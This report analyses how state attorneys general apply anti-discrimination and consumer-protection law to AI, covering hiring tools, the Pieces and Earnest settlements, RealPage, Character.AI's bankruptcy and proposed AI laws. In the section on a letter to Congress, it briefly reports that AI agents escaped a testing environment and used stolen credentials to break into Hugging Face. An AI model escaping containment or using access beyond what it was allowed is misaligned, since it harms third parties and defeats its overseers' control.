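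California is more lenient than New Jersey toward defendants on the question of alternatives. The plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose "equally", which is close to the wording New Jersey dropped. A plaintiff who points to a less discriminatory but slightly less accurate version of the hiring tool might therefore win against an employer in New Jersey but not against a state-supported body in California.

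### Who is liable for a bought-in tool

New Jersey puts liability mainly on the user. A company that buys a discriminatory tool is responsible for the results even if it did not help develop the tool and does not understand how it works. Under the 2025 rules, the company must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a vendor's product complies with the law. According to the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, it may still be liable if those steps fail.

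This gives buyers a strong reason to demand test results and compensation clauses from vendors. The division also urged developers and vendors to test their tools, but its section on liability covers only the businesses that use them. A vendor could still face a claim for aiding and abetting under the Law Against Discrimination, although that generally requires knowing and substantial help.

In California, a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for employment discrimination if it has at least five employees and carries out regulated activities for the employer, Jenkins wrote for the state's Supreme Court in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023). The defendant screened job applicants medically, and the applicants objected to its intrusive questions. A vendor that scores and rejects applicants for an employer is in a similar position. One that only licenses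 software for the employer to run is less clearly an agent. The court left open whether it matters how much control the employer had over the agent's conduct (California Supreme Court, *Supreme Court Minutes*, 2023).

Massachusetts makes the broadest claim, that its anti-discrimination law prohibits developers, suppliers and users from deploying discriminatory technology. A developer could dispute this, because many of the statute's bans apply only to particular parties, such as employers and landlords. But *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, which the office cited, supports the claim more than the advisory explains. In that case, Black and Hispanic police officers sued the state agency responsible for a promotion exam. The court let them pursue a claim that the agency had interfered with their right to equal treatment, even though it was not their employer. A company that designs a hiring test and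 keeps supplying it after learning of its disparate impact seems to be in a similar position.

### Texas requires intent

Texas has a narrower standard for AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. The hiring tool's pass rates would therefore not prove a violation by themselves, but they could support a case that also had other evidence of intent, such as emails in which managers asked for fewer women.

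The Texas act applies to developers as well as users, so it covers more companies than New Jersey's guidance clearly does, but it covers far less of their conduct. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue. The act did not repeal the state's older employment law, which allows disparate impact claims, so a rejected applicant may have a case against an employer even when the attorney general does not.

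### The federal retreat

The federal government has moved in the same direction as Texas. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, as Jaworski and Bernstein (2026), in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*, recount. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, no longer pursues such cases. Federal agencies have also withdrawn or replaced several documents that Massachusetts and New Jersey cited:

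| Document | Cited by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI (2023) | Massachusetts | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EEOC guidance on AI in hiring (2022 and 2023) | New Jersey | The commission removed it from its website in January 2025 |
| White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI (2024) | New Jersey | The White House replaced it in April 2025 |
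| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circulars on explaining credit denials (2022 and 2023) | New Jersey (2022), Massachusetts (2023) | The bureau withdrew both in May 2025 |
| Housing department guidance on tenant screening and advertising (2024) | New Jersey | The department withdrew it in 2025 |

State law does not depend on these documents, which the attorneys general used as supporting arguments. The duties come from state statutes and state court decisions. The April order instructs federal agencies and cannot amend state statutes or Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, which also expressly lets states give workers more protection. Platkin's office made the same argument about state law in its press release announcing the rules, republished by InsiderNJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*. New Jersey also copied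 the 1978 federal guidelines into its own regulation, so the four-fifths rule would probably survive there even if the federal government repealed it.

The loss is greater where a state attorney general enforces federal law directly. The federal statute and its regulation still require lenders to give rejected borrowers specific reasons, but the Massachusetts attorney general can no longer cite a current federal circular that applies this requirement to AI.

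A second executive order, from December 2025, asserts federal authority over AI regulation, according to the law firm Ogletree. A president cannot override state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and general anti-discrimination statutes are hard to challenge as AI regulation because they treat human and automated decisions alike. New Jersey's three provisions on automated hiring tools are more vulnerable to such a challenge because they apply specifically to that technology.

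A constitutional ruling against disparate impact law would threaten the state laws more than either order. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Antonin Scalia questioned whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it can push employers to make decisions based on race. The Supreme Court has not held that the two conflict. If it did, the state laws would also be vulnerable, because the guarantee binds the states.

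## What has enforcement shown about existing law?

Two settlements show most clearly how attorneys general apply existing law to companies that use AI. Texas settled with the medical AI company Pieces Technologies in September 2024, and Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. No court ruled on whether either company had broken the law.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

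Pieces, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that reads patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office said at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

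Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that generative AI presents as fact. For example, a patient summary might list an allergy the patient doesn't have.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated under the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. The office does not appear to have published its own error rate or alleged that a false summary injured a patient.

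The two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises conduct without admitting a violation. A Texas district court must approve such an assurance, under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*, but approval is not a finding that the company broke the law. Pieces accepted these main terms:

- If it advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.
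- It must not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them.
- It must tell customers about the products' known limitations and any harmful uses it knows of or could reasonably discover.

The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end them after one. Pieces paid nothing, although the act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes. The assurance still has some force because Texas law treats a breach as initial evidence of a violation, which the company would then have to rebut.

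Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the rate was "the sole focus" of the agreement. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. Texas Scorecard reported that Pieces told Law360 the agreement did not overtly mention risks from its tools. The company is right that the state accused it of misleading advertising, not of unsafe care. But the agreement also requires it to warn hospitals about ways its products could cause harm.

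### What it would take to support the claim

Very few companies could have people check enough output to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per 100,000. By this report's calculation, which comes from neither party, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

If the true rate of severe errors were exactly 1 in 100,000, each summary would have a 99.999% chance of containing none, and the chance that *n* summaries all contained none would be 0.99999<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% at about 299,600 summaries, so an error-free sample of that size supports the advertised claim with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answer, 300,000.

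A reviewer who spent five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. One severe error in the sample would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries. A smaller test of 3,000 error-free summaries would support only the weaker claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Software could check the summaries faster, but it would miss some errors. If it missed one in five, the company would need about 375,000 summaries.

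The result also depends on what the company counts. Suppose each of 5.4 million summaries contains 20 statements. If Pieces counted errors per summary, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 bad summaries. If it counted them per statement, the same rate could mean about 1,080. The Texas requirement to define the metric and explain the method fixes this problem, but it sets no minimum amount of testing.

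In Massachusetts, the attorney general's office could challenge the same advertisement without proving the true rate, because the office objected in its advisory to "untested and unverified" claims of accuracy. Pieces says it measured its rate, so the dispute would be over whether its tests were enough to support such a small number. Testing only 3,000 summaries, for example, would not verify the claim.

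A court would still have to accept the office's reading. The underlying regulation forbids claims that tend to deceive buyers and doesn't mention testing. But a seller that quotes a figure as precise as 1 per 100,000 implies that it has evidence for it, and a hospital would probably care whether it does.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

Earnest makes and refinances private student loans. Its models scored applicants and recommended whether to lend to them and at what interest rate. Campbell's office alleged that the company had violated Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection act, partly by breaking the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

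The technology was fairly simple. Earnest's first refinancing model was a "scorecard", for which people chose the variables and their weights. But the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions. The case therefore shows much more about how the office treats scoring formulas than about how it would treat a large language model.

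The US Department of Education calculates a "cohort default rate" for each college, based on how many of its former students default on their loans. Earnest included this rate in its refinancing scores until September 2017, so an applicant could get a worse score because others from the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleged that this had a disparate impact, penalising Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

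This claim may have been too old to bring in court. Massachusetts gives the attorney general four years to sue over a consumer protection violation, and Earnest had stopped using the rate almost eight years before the settlement. The office would have needed a reason to extend the deadline, such as an agreement with Earnest during the investigation.

Until June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. The rule rejected them before they could submit a full application and did not consider whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created "a risk" of discrimination by national origin. Earnest could have argued that federal lending rules let a lender consider immigration status when it bears on the lender's ability to collect the debt. That argument is harder to make for a rule that ignores everything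 else about an applicant, but no judge decided the question.

When Earnest rejected an applicant, its employees chose the legally required reasons for the rejection letter from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out educational factors the models used, so employees sometimes picked a different reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

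This is the black-box problem the Massachusetts advisory described. The office's claim about it is its strongest because a federal statute explicitly requires reasons and the claim doesn't depend on statistics about race.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest had also trained its refinancing model on arbitrary human choices and designed its model for new student loans partly to replicate the resulting decisions. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion complied with fair lending law, but the officer never received a certificate.

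The office treated these failures as a possible violation in themselves. It reasoned that Earnest had advertised its lending technology and that consumers reasonably expected that technology to comply with the law. This goes further than the advisory, which objected to untested claims that a system is free from bias. The office did not identify any such claim by Earnest. A court might find that some of the failures were negligent, and negligence alone does not violate Chapter 93A.

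Some of the allegations were about human underwriters, who could override the models at their discretion until 2018. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. An underwriter could give someone at a top law firm better terms than the score supported.

### What Earnest had to change

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million within 30 days. Campbell's office can give the money to consumers or put it in the state's general fund, so the settlement doesn't guarantee compensation for rejected applicants.

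The other terms affect how Earnest builds and runs its models. It must test its lending models and automatic rejection rules for fairness every year. A new or updated model, or a credible complaint from an employee, can trigger further tests. It must also set up an internal oversight team, let staff report possible bias without retaliation, and keep an inventory of the algorithms and training data it uses. It must document its lending decisions and keep the records for four years.

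The assurance bans the cohort default rate and college rankings as inputs, ends the green-card rule, and stops Earnest from asking for access to applicants' social media accounts. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, which people can inspect to see what produced a decision. That is stricter than the federal statute, under which a lender can use any type of model as long as it gives accurate reasons.

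Earnest has 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any problems, and 60 more to report to the attorney general. It then files annual reports for three years.

| | Pieces Technologies, Texas | Earnest, Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal theory | Deceptive advertising of accuracy | Unfair and deceptive lending, including disparate impact and inaccurate rejection letters |
| Allegedly injured party | Hospitals that bought the software | Loan applicants, especially Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants |
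| Payment | None | $2.5 million |
| Other remedy | Explain advertised metrics or hire an auditor; disclose known risks | Test and document models; stop using certain inputs; report to the state |
| Admission | None; the company denied wrongdoing | None; the company denied the allegations |
| Court ruling on the merits | None | None |

The difference in remedies makes some sense. A hospital that knows how a vendor measured its error rate can ask for better evidence or buy another product. Loan applicants usually can't examine the lender's model, so disclosure alone would have done little to help Earnest's applicants.

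Settlements are weak evidence that a legal theory is right. A company may settle to avoid the expense or bad publicity of a trial, and Pieces could settle without paying anything. The Texas theory would probably hold up in court, since false claims about a product are what consumer protection acts most plainly forbid and the main dispute would be over the facts. The claim that failing to test is itself unfair or deceptive is much less certain.

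The federal part of the Earnest theory has also become less secure, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since moved to drop disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Campbell's office could still argue that the same conduct is unfair under state law.

### What the five offices have done since

Four of the five offices have sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, under competition law. California and Oregon joined a federal suit against the company in August 2024, Massachusetts joined in January 2025, and New Jersey filed a separate suit in April 2025. In Texas, Paxton opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Bonta began investigating xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of women and children that people had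 made with its Grok chatbot.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, some of which could present themselves as therapists or doctors. Massachusetts and other states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so a buyer might acquire millions of users' private conversations.

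Two days later, on 14 October, Campbell and other attorneys general told the Delaware bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Oregon joined the filing (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). The filing reserved the states' right to object but was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

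Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. later opposed the sale of the user data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* includes California, New Jersey and Oregon, but not Massachusetts or Texas.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court was due to decide on 7 and 8 December whether to approve the sale (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

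### The attorneys general ask Congress for new law

Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in a September 2026 letter to regulate the AI industry. Massachusetts, California, New Jersey and Oregon signed it, but Texas did not. The letter cited a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the site. OpenAI knew what the agents could do but neither monitored nor stopped them, according to *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026).

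Consumer protection acts don't fit an incident like this well. No false advertisement led anyone to buy the escaped agents, and the direct victim was another company. Computer crime laws cover such break-ins, but they generally require intent, and that requirement is hard to apply when no person chose the target.

The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the group wanted from any federal law:

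- expert-led federal oversight of safety testing
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are not under pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal rules

The last demand would let attorneys general keep their existing powers and gain new ones, so the letter supports both more regulation and a larger role for its signatories. None of the five demands mentions false advertising or discrimination, so the letter doesn't suggest that the signatories consider existing law useless against either.

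### The Massachusetts AI bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI provisions to an economic development bill. The provisions would require leading AI developers to let outside evaluators assess their most capable models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would look for risks of catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The findings would become public, but the state could not use them to halt development, Ryan reported.

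The developer Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI prefers a uniform standard based on an Illinois law that requires an annual audit, mainly to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. It argues that the Massachusetts reviews would delay the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, one version of the bill, would also require developers to send the attorney general a redacted copy of their audit reports. If a developer advertised a model as safe while its own reports described serious problems, her office could use those reports as evidence under Chapter 93A.

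The provisions are not yet law. The House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the bill without them, and six legislators have been negotiating a compromise since 30 July. The talks were still stuck on 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI provisions out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

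### Could federal law block these cases?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Forty attorneys general objected that it would be "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump backed another attempt to block such laws later that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), but Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill.

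The House text would have left much of existing law in place. It exempted laws of general application, provided that a state applied them to AI in the same way as to other systems with comparable functions. A case like the one against Pieces would almost certainly have been exempt, because Texas could have made the same accusation about a blood test or ordinary software.

Earnest's case is less clear. The ban on credit discrimination applies to both human and automated decisions, and the settlement also requires the company to review its human underwriters' decisions every year. But Earnest could have argued that the duty to use interpretable models and list their training data applies only to algorithms. The exception would have protected the state's right to bring a discrimination case more clearly than its right to demand those remedies.

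Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Massachusetts bill on catastrophic risk would be a much easier target for such a lawsuit, or for a future ban from Congress, than a general consumer protection act.
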